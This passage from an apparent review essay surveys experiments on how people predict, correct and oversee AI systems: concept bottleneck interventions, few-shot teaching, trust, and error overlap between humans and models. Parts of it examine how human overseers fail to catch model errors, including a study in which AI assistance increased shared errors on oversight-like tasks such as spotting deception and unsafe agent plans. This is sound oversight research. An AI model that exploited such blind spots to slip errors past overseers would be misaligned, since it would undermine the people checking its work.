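Kelly and colleagues also found that people rely less on their own ability when they judge an AI than when they judge another person. When participants estimated other people's abilities, the best explanation was that they started from their own abilities and adjusted. For AI systems, the explanation that they made their estimates independently of their own abilities fitted slightly better. This seems to conflict with the experiment on economic choices, where people projected themselves onto a chatbot about as much as onto other people. The type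 of task may explain the difference, because people expect computers to know more facts than they do but have no obvious reason to expect a computer to choose differently about a gift to a stranger.

### A shared explanation

These findings largely fit a single explanation: people predict a system's behaviour from their own sense of which cases are alike, as Shepard's law implies, and go wrong where the system represents similarity differently. The soccer puzzles looked nearly identical to people, but Llama-2 solved only one of them. Parents took the chatbot's stranger mistakes as a worse sign than equally useless answers that were closer to a good one. People who think of a feed in terms of likes and topics would not think to consider commas.

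Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because distance is the same in both directions and inferences from difficulty are not. People doubt that a system can solve a hard problem after it fails an easy one, but they infer little from its success on the easy one. Projection may be a sensible starting point for someone who knows only that a system's developers trained it on human writing. The problem is that people correct it slowly and incompletely when they see evidence.

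The language models in these experiments were GPT-4o or older, and newer models will make different mistakes. He and colleagues argue that people will still project their own preferences onto newer models. If a cautious person and a bold one each expect the same model to choose as they would, at least one of them must be wrong, however good the model is. That argument is weaker if the model adapts its choices to each user. The results on difficulty may change more. If a model solves nearly every problem that an ordinary person can judge, its failures will mostly be on problems whose difficulty the person can't assess.

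None of these experiments measured both the similarities people see and those in the system's representations, so the most important part of the explanation remains untested. Vafa and colleagues have released their survey data, which would make a test fairly easy. Researchers could ask people how similar the questions in each pair are, calculate the same similarities from an open model's representations, and check whether people's expectations fail most often where the two differ. Analysing same-task pairs separately from pairs that span two tasks would show whether fine or coarse disagreement causes more of the errors.

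## Experiments on correcting and teaching a system

A person who can predict a model's mistakes may still be unable to fix them. A dermatologist can always overrule one diagnosis, but can explain the error to the software only if both can express the relevant distinction. For example, telling the software to ignore rulers does nothing if no part of it represents rulers. Some researchers have built a shared vocabulary into a model and let people use it to make corrections, while others have studied teaching by example. Here too, any conclusions about grain are inferences.

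### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an old idea for letting people correct a model's intermediate steps. The first part of such a model, g, turns a picture x into scores for human-named concepts, such as wing colour. The second part, f, receives only those scores, so the model's answer is f(g(x)). In an intervention, a person changes a score that looks wrong and f recalculates the answer.

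*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bird whose striped chest the model fails to detect. The table works through a similar case with invented numbers. The model classifies a bird as either a Savannah sparrow, which has a striped chest, or a Le Conte's sparrow, which has warmer colours. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and gives the Savannah sparrow a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)).

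| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Score after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Total, z** | | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| **Probability of Savannah sparrow** | | 27% | 93% |

The person only has to see the stripes, not know which species has them. This is the method's main attraction, since many people can describe a bird without knowing its species.

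Koh and colleagues trained a model of this kind on 112 attributes and 200 species of bird. Their most accurate version misidentified 19.9 percent of birds, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. They simulated interventions by copying the correct attribute values from the dataset. Accuracy improved substantially, but only when they corrected several groups of attributes. They describe these results as optimistic because real experts make mistakes.

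### Distinctions missing from the list

Suppose the same model also has to recognise song sparrows. A song sparrow has a striped chest and none of the warm colours, but its stripes are coarser than a Savannah sparrow's and usually meet in a dark spot. With correct scores, both birds get 1, 0 and 0, so f has to give them the same answer, and no truthful correction can separate them. The person could enter a false value to force the right answer, but that amounts to overruling the model.

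A longer list of attributes helps only if it contains the right distinction. Koh and colleagues' 112 attributes could describe far more than 200 species, but the labels described species rather than individual birds. If most crows in the data had black wings, the researchers labelled every crow as having black wings. This removed noise, but it also prevented the model from learning from differences between individual crows.

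A model can also encode a missing distinction in the scores it does have. Suppose it learns to score the striped chest at 0.9 for Savannah sparrows and 0.6 for song sparrows, and f learns to use the difference. A person looking at a song sparrow sees stripes and changes 0.6 to 1. The correction is accurate, but it makes the model more confident that the bird is a Savannah sparrow. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes this danger with the example of a beak score that doesn't depend on the beak. The audit tests whether scores depend on what a person would look at, but it doesn't test what happens when people change the scores.

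Koh and colleagues saw a related failure in a model that graded knee X-rays. When they trained both parts together and gave the concepts too little weight, replacing the model's scores with the true ones slightly increased its error. Training f on true concept values instead made interventions more effective but made the model somewhat less accurate without them. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a simulation on birds in which raising the scores of all the concepts that were present increased accuracy from 76.5 to 83.2 percent. This intervention corrected 61 percent of the errors but also changed 10 percent of the answers that had been right.

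A shared name is weak evidence of a shared concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the pictures. Rane and colleagues connect this general problem to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, a part of it or a stage of its life, and the pointing is consistent with all three.

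### Larger vocabularies

Replacing the fixed list with ordinary language can let people express more distinctions. The model in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes a caption for a picture and classifies the picture from the caption alone, so a person can correct the classification by adding words to the caption. On images from the classes the model most often got wrong, adding one phrase raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points. But the researchers chose each phrase because it was typical of the correct class, which a person who didn't know the answer couldn't do.

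Another approach is to arrange concepts in a hierarchy, so that a correction at one level carries over to others. In simulations from *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), removing a wrongly detected concept fixed the answer for 19 percent more images than in a model with a flat list. This suggests that coarse and fine concepts are more useful for correction when the model also represents how they are related.

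Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines will need new words for concepts that only one side has. They think a good new word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

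A system without the right concept may also misinterpret a correction. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm down so that it will carry cups close to the table. If the robot has no measure of distance from the table, it will attribute the push to something it can represent and infer the wrong preference.

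Their solution is to have the robot estimate how well any goal it can represent explains the push. The robot assumes that a person makes a correction with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the goal the robot attributes to the person. If the push has a high cost under every goal the robot can represent, its estimate of β falls towards zero and it learns little from the push. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, reports that the method significantly reduced unintended learning without making relevant corrections less effective. The method works less well when the robot can represent many goals, because one of them may fit the push by accident. A large vision model has thousands of features, so almost any correction might have a plausible but wrong explanation in terms of them.

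### What people do with the controls

All the interventions on concept scores described so far were simulated. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people made them. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The software showed its own diagnosis, which was right for seven of the ten photographs, and its scores for 22 clinical concepts, such as plaque and scale, with a slider to change each score. All the experts could use the sliders, and seven did. Half of the twelve also saw heatmaps of where the software had detected each concept.

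When experts left the sliders alone, they agreed with the software's diagnosis about 82 percent of the time, almost 12 points above its accuracy. When they used the sliders, they had agreed with its original diagnosis only 66 percent of the time, 4 points below its accuracy. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions helped experts match their trust to the software's accuracy.

These percentages are shares of diagnoses, not of people. Experts agreed with the software on 72 of the 88 diagnoses where they didn't touch a slider, and on 21 of the 32 where they did. A simpler explanation for this difference may be that experts who already disagree with the software have more reason to adjust its concepts. Agreement would then be lower in those cases even if the sliders taught the experts nothing. The 70 percent accuracy also refers to all ten photographs, not just the ones on which experts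 intervened.

Furby and colleagues report that agreement rose to 78 percent after interventions, but this counts a match with any diagnosis the software gave along the way. An expert who made the software switch between the two possible diagnoses would count as agreeing with it whichever one they chose. Agreement with its final diagnosis was still 21 out of 32. The experts who used the sliders were right 78.6 percent of the time and the others 78.0 percent, so there is no sign that correcting the concepts made them better at diagnosis.

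The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack with advice from a model. One version of the model was 98.9 percent accurate and the other 81.3 percent. With each version, some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw concepts such as the total value of their cards, and half could change those concepts. On the 60 moves where participants intervened, they agreed with the model's advice 77 percent of the time before the intervention and with its final advice 83 percent of the time.

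Accuracy did not rise in the same way. Among people with sliders but no heatmaps, those who intervened on the accurate model made the best move 84 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for those who didn't. With the less accurate model, the figures were 84 and 76 percent. Interventions had no significant overall effect on accuracy, and people chose whether to intervene. More agreement without more accuracy can be a sign of overtrust.

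In both studies, interventions usually made the concept scores more accurate, but they improved the final answers only for the less accurate Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models used the concepts differently from people. For example, a doctor and a model can both classify a lesion as scaly but draw different conclusions from that. A shared vocabulary lets a person correct g, but the person also needs to know how f will use the correction.

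### Clear and fuzzy concepts

Bogani and colleagues point out that the expert study had no group without the software and no group that saw only its diagnosis, so it can't separate the effects of the advice, the concepts and the sliders. They ran two larger studies that included these groups. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as time pressure. In the other, 342 people distinguished Savannah from Le Conte's sparrows, using concepts such as a striped chest. Each model had six concepts and was right about eight of the ten items each person saw.

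| Support from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

With the sparrows, people changed 33 percent of the concepts the model got wrong and 5 percent of those it got right. They identified 88 percent of birds correctly when they intervened and 79 percent when they didn't. With the emails, they changed 22 percent of the wrong concepts and 9 percent of the right ones, and intervening made no significant difference to their accuracy.

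About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. The whole group's accuracy on sparrows was 83 percent, compared with 79 percent for people who saw only the answer, but this difference is not significant. Leaving out those who never changed a concept raises the group's accuracy to 86 percent, which is significantly better than seeing only the answer. The people who intervened may have been more motivated, though Bogani and colleagues note that the same exclusion made no difference with emails.

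The sparrow result is more interesting for grain because most participants were probably novices, yet they could correct the model on a fine distinction between two species. They could do this because the concepts broke the distinction down into parts they could see. Novices may therefore be able to use a finer distinction than they would draw unprompted, if someone has described it in terms of visible features. The emails differed from the sparrows in familiarity as well as in how clear the concepts were, so the comparison can't show that clarity alone made the difference. But it suggests that correcting a judgement about whether an answer is evasive will be harder than correcting one about a bird's chest pattern.

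### Teaching with a few examples

An intervention changes one answer and leaves the model as it was. To change how a model treats future cases, a person usually has to give it examples, and how far it generalises from them depends on its representations. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out how agreement should affect this. They imagined a teacher who describes a new object by saying which of two familiar objects it is closer to. If the student disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of such comparisons, each one conveys

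C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1 ÷ C. With 10 percent disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many as with perfect agreement, and with 30 percent, 8.4 times as many. With 50 percent, no number is enough. Beyond that, learning gets easier again, because a student who knows that 90 percent of comparisons are reversed can reverse them all. Plotted against agreement, performance should therefore be U-shaped.

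Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how well 491 vision models agreed with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's representations, using 1 to 80 examples per class. The models with the highest agreement learned best, but those with the lowest agreement learned better than those in the middle. Agreement accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in how well the models learned from one example per class.

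The U-shape is weaker support for the theory than it looks. The theory puts the lowest point at 50 percent disagreement, whereas the test put it at the average agreement of the 491 models. Models with low agreement may also have learned well for reasons unrelated to reversed comparisons. For example, the BEiT models all had very low agreement but learned well, possibly because of their training. The later AligNet experiment is better evidence that high agreement helps, because it raised agreement within the same models and usually improved learning from one example.

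The measure of agreement that best predicted learning used the size of the similarity ratings, not just their order. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that the sizes carry information about fine-grained differences. But the sizes also reflect the gaps between broad categories, so this result is weak evidence about which grain matters.

*Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (Peng, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing grain itself. It trained models to sort images into a limited set of prototypes, then gradually reduced how many distinctions the models made. In one test, a model that had learned ten kinds of clothing had to sort them into tops, shoes and other items after seeing one example of each group. Models that made too many distinctions learned poorly, because they could generalize little from one example of a shirt to coats. Accuracy rose to about 70 percent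 as similar kinds merged, then fell once the models could no longer separate items that belonged in different groups.

With many examples, any model that made enough distinctions did about equally well. The best grain depended on the task, and the choice of grain mattered most when examples were scarce, as they are when a busy overseer makes a correction. In a separate study, people who saw pictures of the models' prototypes could choose a model with a suitable level of detail for a given task. Peng and colleagues varied how finely the models divided things up, not how well the models agreed with people, but their result supports the view that the right grain is the one the task requires.

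### When machines teach people

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, varied agreement directly, with machines as teachers and 480 people as students. The teacher and student each had a grid of the same items, but the researchers had moved some items in one of the grids. The items were either plain squares or stick-figure dinosaurs whose features varied with their position. The teacher was given the category of every item and revealed one example per category, chosen using its own grid. The student then labeled the rest. A teacher whose grid differed from the student's might choose an example that was at the center of the category in its own grid but at the edge in the student's.

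Students generally learned more from teachers whose grids were closer to their own, and a closer match could make up for a lot of error. A teacher that made no mistakes but had an agreement of 0.3 did about as well as one that mislabelled 40 percent of items but had an agreement of 0.8. The researchers varied the error rate after the experiment by recalculating the results, so no student learned from an unreliable teacher. The pattern was also less clear when each category filled a column of the grid, partly because people expected other arrangements and labelled the items accordingly.

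If the same holds when people teach machines, a dermatologist who is always right could still be a poor teacher for software that groups lesions differently. This is an inference, though simulations with machines as both teacher and student gave similar results. Unlike the teachers in this experiment, a person correcting software can add more examples when the first ones fail.

The researchers report a single agreement score, but the experiment's design suggests how grain could matter. Swapping two neighbouring items usually leaves both in the same category when each category fills a quarter of the grid, but moving an item one step sideways changes its category when each category fills a column. Small disagreements should therefore do more harm when categories are narrow, which the researchers could check with the data they already have.

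### Do shared concepts have to come first?

A system can also learn something about what people want from their corrections. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that a system can't learn people's values from their behaviour without taking account of the concepts behind it. Someone standing in a bike lane may not know that it is one, and an observer who overlooks this could conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

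The formal setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches a person act and infers the rewards R that they are pursuing. The usual method assumes that the person knows how the world works. Rane and colleagues instead infer the rewards together with T̃, the person's simplified picture of the world:

P(R, T̃ | path) = P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) ÷ P(path).

In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through an unlocked building. Suppose an observer thinks at first that she is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know about the building or not. She goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the building concludes that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who considers both possibilities gives that a probability of only two thirds, because she would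 also go there if she preferred the bakery but didn't know how to reach it. If she later goes to a bakery with an open entrance, the second observer can work out both her preference and what she didn't know.

Rane and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much worse a system could do by ignoring the person's picture of the world. The limit is proportional to the largest difference between that picture and the real world, and to γ ÷ (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases γ ÷ (1 − γ)² from 90 to 9,900. The limit does not show how large the loss usually is.

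In the experiment, 100 people watched simulated characters walk through three small mazes with shortcuts that some characters hadn't noticed, and then judged which of two goals each character preferred. In the hardest case, the character preferred a goal that it could reach without shortcuts in only one of the three mazes. Seventy percent of people judged this case correctly, compared with at least 98 percent in the other cases. The rewards-only method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one.

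The instructions told people that some characters might not be paying attention to the shortcuts, and the joint method also had this possibility built in. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can allow for a known difference in concepts, but not that people or machines can discover an unknown one. It also gives a reason to doubt that concepts have to be shared, because the successful observer knew about the shortcuts and the character did not. The observer instead needed an accurate idea of the character's concepts.

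### Correcting answers without shared concepts

Critics of the argument can also say that people often correct outputs without sharing the concepts behind them. A doctor who knows a mole is harmless can overrule the software without knowing how it represents moles. The expert study fits this objection, since doctors who adjusted the concepts were hardly more accurate than those who didn't. The U-shape fits it too, because some models that agreed poorly with people still learned well from a few labels. Sucholutsky and Griffiths themselves describe high agreement as often sufficient but not necessary.

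The objection holds when the person knows the right answer and only the current case matters. It fails when someone can see a sparrow's stripes but can't name the species, because they can't replace the model's answer with a better one. They need a concept fine enough to tell the two species apart, and both they and the model must connect it to the same part of the picture.

It is also weaker when a correction has to carry over to other cases. A model can learn a distinction from enough labelled examples even if its original groupings were unlike a person's. But when it is given only one or two examples, those groupings largely determine which of its other answers change, as with the mole photographed beside a ruler.

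## Experiments on trust and catching errors

An overseer who can neither predict nor correct a model still has to decide whether to accept each answer. Relying on a model appropriately is different from feeling that it deserves trust, because reliance is a behaviour rather than an attitude. A busy doctor, for example, may follow software they distrust. Good feelings about a system can also mislead. People felt surest about the vision model whose features they located least accurately, and people who adjusted a system's concepts then agreed more with its advice but were no more accurate.

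*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured both trust and reliance. Participants' ratings of their advisers mostly matched how far they relied on them, except when they received no feedback. Without feedback, they relied on bad advisers as readily as on good ones, yet after a conversation they rated the unhelpful assistants as less persuasive and more deceptive. A trust questionnaire therefore can't replace counting how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

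### How shared errors hide

Suppose a doctor and a program each misjudge 20 percent of moles, and every mole is either harmless or a melanoma. Their errors could fall on entirely different moles, fall on exactly the same moles, or overlap only by chance. In the last case, both are wrong about 4 percent of moles (0.2 × 0.2).

| | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors are identical |
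|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| One right, one wrong | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 100% | 94% | 80% |

The program is equally accurate in all three columns, but disagreement alerts the doctor to all of its errors in the first, 80 percent in the second and none in the third. A doctor who never learns the true diagnoses might judge the program by how often its diagnoses match their own. They would then estimate its accuracy at 60, 68 and 100 percent respectively, so the program would seem best when its errors are hardest to catch.

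Similar errors have the advantage of limiting the harm when people can't tell good advice from bad. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) illustrates this with a diagram of best and worst cases. If a doctor and a program are each right on 80 percent of moles and never err on the same one, the doctor would be right on 100 percent after settling every disagreement correctly, but on only 60 percent after settling every one wrongly. If their errors are independent, those figures are 96 and 64 percent, and if their errors are identical, both are 80 percent. A program with different errors can therefore help or harm the doctor more, so which kind is better depends on what people do when the program contradicts them.

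### Advisers that err as people do

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran experiments with 901 people on three tasks. Participants judged whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether someone wanted to see a speed date again. In the first experiment, about 100 people per task answered 50 questions without advice, which showed where people tend to go wrong.

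The researchers then built artificial advisers by taking the correct answers and reversing some of them. Human-like advisers were wrong on questions most people got wrong, dissimilar advisers were wrong on questions most people got right, and a third kind made errors at random. Within each task, the three kinds were equally accurate. One set matched the accuracy of a majority vote among people (60 to 76 percent), and another was right 84 percent of the time.

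Another 596 people each worked with one adviser. For every question they gave an answer, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. They learned the correct answers during the first 25 questions but not during the last 25, when they earned or lost money for each answer.

Participants rated human-like advisers higher than dissimilar ones by 0.4 points for usefulness and 0.6 for predictability, on five-point scales. They also estimated that the human-like advisers were 6 percentage points more accurate, although both kinds were equally accurate. Only the predictability ratings differed significantly between human-like and random advisers. For usefulness and accuracy, people seem to have penalized strange errors more than they rewarded familiar ones.

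The study had participants rate how predictable the advisers felt, but didn't ask them to predict the advisers' answers. The ratings may still have had some basis, because participants' answers before seeing the advice matched a human-like adviser's 74 percent of the time and a dissimilar one's 43 percent. Someone who expected the adviser to agree with them would have predicted the human-like one much better.

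When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched to it 43 percent of the time if the adviser was human-like and 26 percent if it was dissimilar. But dissimilar advisers contradicted people's first answers on 57 percent of questions, compared with 26 percent for human-like ones. Dissimilar advisers therefore changed more answers overall, 15 percent compared with 11 percent.

People took more of both the good and the bad advice from human-like advisers. The regression that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report implies roughly these rates:

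| Adviser | Correct opposing advice taken | Incorrect opposing advice taken |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 47% | 34% |
| Random errors | 37% | 21% |
| Dissimilar | 36% | 12% |

The researchers report no evidence that similarity affects how well people distinguish good advice from bad. Their estimates suggest otherwise. The gap between the two columns is 13 points for human-like advisers and 23 for dissimilar ones, and the gap for dissimilar advisers is significantly larger than the gap for random ones. Participants could have done this without understanding the dissimilar advisers, because those advisers gave bad advice on questions that most people found easy, where participants had good reason to keep their own answer.

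Final accuracy was slightly higher with dissimilar advisers, though the difference was only borderline significant. Human-like advisers came closer to the best result possible for them. The researchers measured this as the share of questions answered correctly at the end, among those that the person or the adviser had initially answered correctly. This measure favors human-like advisers because it counts every question that both initially got right as a success.

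These advisers had no representations, so any link to grain is an inference. A model that shares people's fine distinctions should struggle with the same close cases and make similar errors. A model that disagrees with people about broad categories should sometimes fail on cases they find easy, such as telling a lizard from a fruit. If so, improving coarse agreement would remove many of the errors that people catch most easily. The model would be more accurate and deserve more trust, but people would catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. Improving fine agreement could then make those errors overlap even more with the overseer's own.

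Real models are probably less extreme than these advisers, and the participants were members of the public rather than professionals. Each question had only two possible answers, so the study couldn't compare a near miss with an absurd mistake on the same question.

### Evidence that counts twice

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, describe the same conflict as a tradeoff between alignment and complementarity. People's trust depends heavily on whether an AI agrees with them where they feel confident, but a team gains most when the AI is right where the person is wrong. They argue that no single model can do best at both, and propose a system that switches between a model trained to agree and one trained to complement. But if the switch depends on how confident the person is, the system will tend to confirm their most confident mistakes.

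A shared error can also make someone too sure of a conclusion, because agreement seems like independent confirmation. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat each party's evidence as a set of cues and let λ stand for the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In the case of a mole, the cues might be its border, colour and size. A person who ignores the overlap adds the two bodies of evidence as though they were separate. Their accuracy is then

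Φ((h + a) ÷ √(2(h + a + 2λa))),

where h and a are the amounts of evidence that the person and the AI have, and Φ converts a score on the normal curve into a probability. With h = 1.42 and no AI, the person is right 80 percent of the time. An AI with a = 0.47 would be right 69 percent of the time by itself. If all its cues are new to the person, it raises their accuracy to 83 percent. If the person already has all of them, counting them twice lowers it to 79 percent.

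In this model, making an AI more capable can therefore make the person less accurate, but only slightly. If a person starts at 80 percent and gives the AI's evidence full weight, their accuracy never falls below about 78.6 percent, whatever the overlap or the AI's capability. Overlap does more harm by limiting how much the AI can improve the person's accuracy.

When Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset of 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with an AI, they found that the larger problem was too little trust. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Better-calibrated trust would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people working with it. The data contained too little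 overlap to show clearly whether people double-counted.

Shared cues are a closer measure of representational agreement than shared errors, since two parties who encode the same features of a mole will draw on the same evidence. But λ doesn't distinguish broad cues from fine ones. A doctor and a program could share every cue that separates moles from burns but none that separate a harmless mole from a melanoma. In that case, all the program's evidence about whether a mole is a melanoma would be new to the doctor.

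### Advice can create the overlap

In practice, people see the model's answer before they settle on their own, and this can increase the overlap between their errors and the model's, which has been treated as fixed so far. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured errors with and without assistance on 3,957 items from tasks that resemble oversight, such as spotting deception, judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe and checking facts. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters for each item.

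Without assistance, the human groups were right on 62.5 percent of items and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3 percent. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of items, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78 percent accuracy. Both were wrong on the other 22 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13 percent, so people and the model tended to get the same items wrong.

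Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The errors changed, but overall accuracy hardly did, at 61.7 and 64.5 percent.

| Human accuracy | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
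| Where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Human accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points on items where the models were right. But with Sonnet's suggestions, people and the model were both wrong on about 28 percent of items, up from 22 percent without them. An overall score would not show this trade-off, which matters because the overseer's job is to catch the model's errors. For example, on detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 percent with Gemini's.

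Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time in one set of tasks about deception and 16 percent in another about values. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so assistance may not have caused all the change. The obvious precaution is for overseers to record their own judgement before they see the model's, as participants in the similar-adviser experiments did.

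The study shows that low error overlap before deployment doesn't guarantee low overlap in use. It didn't measure anyone's representations, so it can't show whether the lost corrections involved fine or broad distinctions.

### Strange but predictable errors

People may object less to a strange error if they can tell when it will happen. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each of 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams for half the participants and on the most complex for the others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

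The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, which wasn't a significant difference. This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiments, where people lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. But in the new study, errors on easy diagrams did hurt participants' expectations of how much AI would help them significantly more than errors on hard diagrams.

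Anthis and colleagues suggest that whether a system's errors fit people's expectations matters separately from how clearly people can see the pattern of errors. People rely on a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In this experiment the pattern was easy to see because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and a summary followed. Errors scattered among hard-to-recognise cases might have reduced the bids more.

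The result is only weak evidence that strange errors don't harm reliance, because the uncertainty allows for an effect of about three cents, which is as large as the effect of two additional errors. An average bid also doesn't show whether people relied on the tool appropriately. To do that, they would have to bid less on the diagrams it was going to get wrong.

If clarity does matter more than resemblance, an overseer could manage without sharing the model's categories at either grain, as long as a simple rule described the model's failures. For example, a dermatologist who knew that a program fails whenever a photograph contains a ruler could rely on it for every other photograph. This inference comes from diagrams, where difficulty was visible, but many fine-grained failures have no visible sign.

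### The same values, a different decision

People can also agree with an adviser's reasons but not its decision, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated these two kinds of agreement using eight everyday dilemmas and 121 participants. A questionnaire first measured what each participant valued. Three AI advisers then responded to each dilemma. One matched the participant's values in both its decision and its reasons, one only in its decision, and one only in its reasons.

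In one dilemma, the user had to choose between attending a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For a user who put caring for others above achievement, the fully matching adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. The decision-matching adviser also recommended the party, but as a way to build a reputation. The reason-matching adviser recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

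Participants most often said they would ask the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision (40 percent of choices), followed by the adviser that shared both (31 percent) and the one that shared only their decision (29 percent). Like the people who took opposing advice from human-like advisers, they seemed open to disagreement from a source that resembled them. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative framed in terms they accept.

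This preference didn't carry over when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or replying to an apology. The fully matching adviser gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the reason-matching one, and no adviser was clearly preferred. Participants also became less willing to use any of the advisers as the AI's role grew. They declined all three 12 percent of the time when they would only consult the adviser, 27 percent when it would draft a message, and 38 percent when it would act for them.

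All these choices were hypothetical, and the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study measured preference rather than appropriate reliance. It also had no adviser that differed from participants on both the decision and the reasons, which makes it hard to know whether participants valued the shared reasons or just liked hearing the other side.

One might compare sharing a broad reason, such as the value of caring for others, to coarse agreement, and sharing a specific decision about one party to fine agreement. The analogy is loose, because applying a value to a case isn't the same as seeing which cases are alike. If it holds, broad agreement may be enough for people to listen to an adviser, but they would also want agreement on particular cases before handing over control.

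### Agreement in confidence

Most of the agreement discussed so far makes a model's errors harder to catch. Agreement in confidence need not. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, define it for questions with a yes or no answer. Let h be the person's confidence that the answer is yes, and b the AI's. The two are perfectly aligned if

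P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

The condition is that "yes" never becomes less likely to be right when the person or the AI becomes more confident in it. Suppose a doctor thinks a group of moles are probably melanomas. If 70 percent of the moles to which the program assigns a confidence of 0.6 are melanomas, but only 50 percent of those at 0.8 are, the condition fails. The doctor should then trust the program less when it is more confident, which few people would guess.

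When the condition holds, the doctor needs only one threshold for each level of their own confidence, such as "if I'm unsure, treat the mole as a melanoma when the program is above 0.4". With four levels of human confidence and 13 levels of AI confidence, the doctor has to learn four thresholds instead of the right decision for each of 52 combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that this makes learning easier. In general, the expected loss over T decisions, compared with the best possible policy, can grow at least as fast as √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With perfect alignment, it need not grow faster than √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of AI levels.

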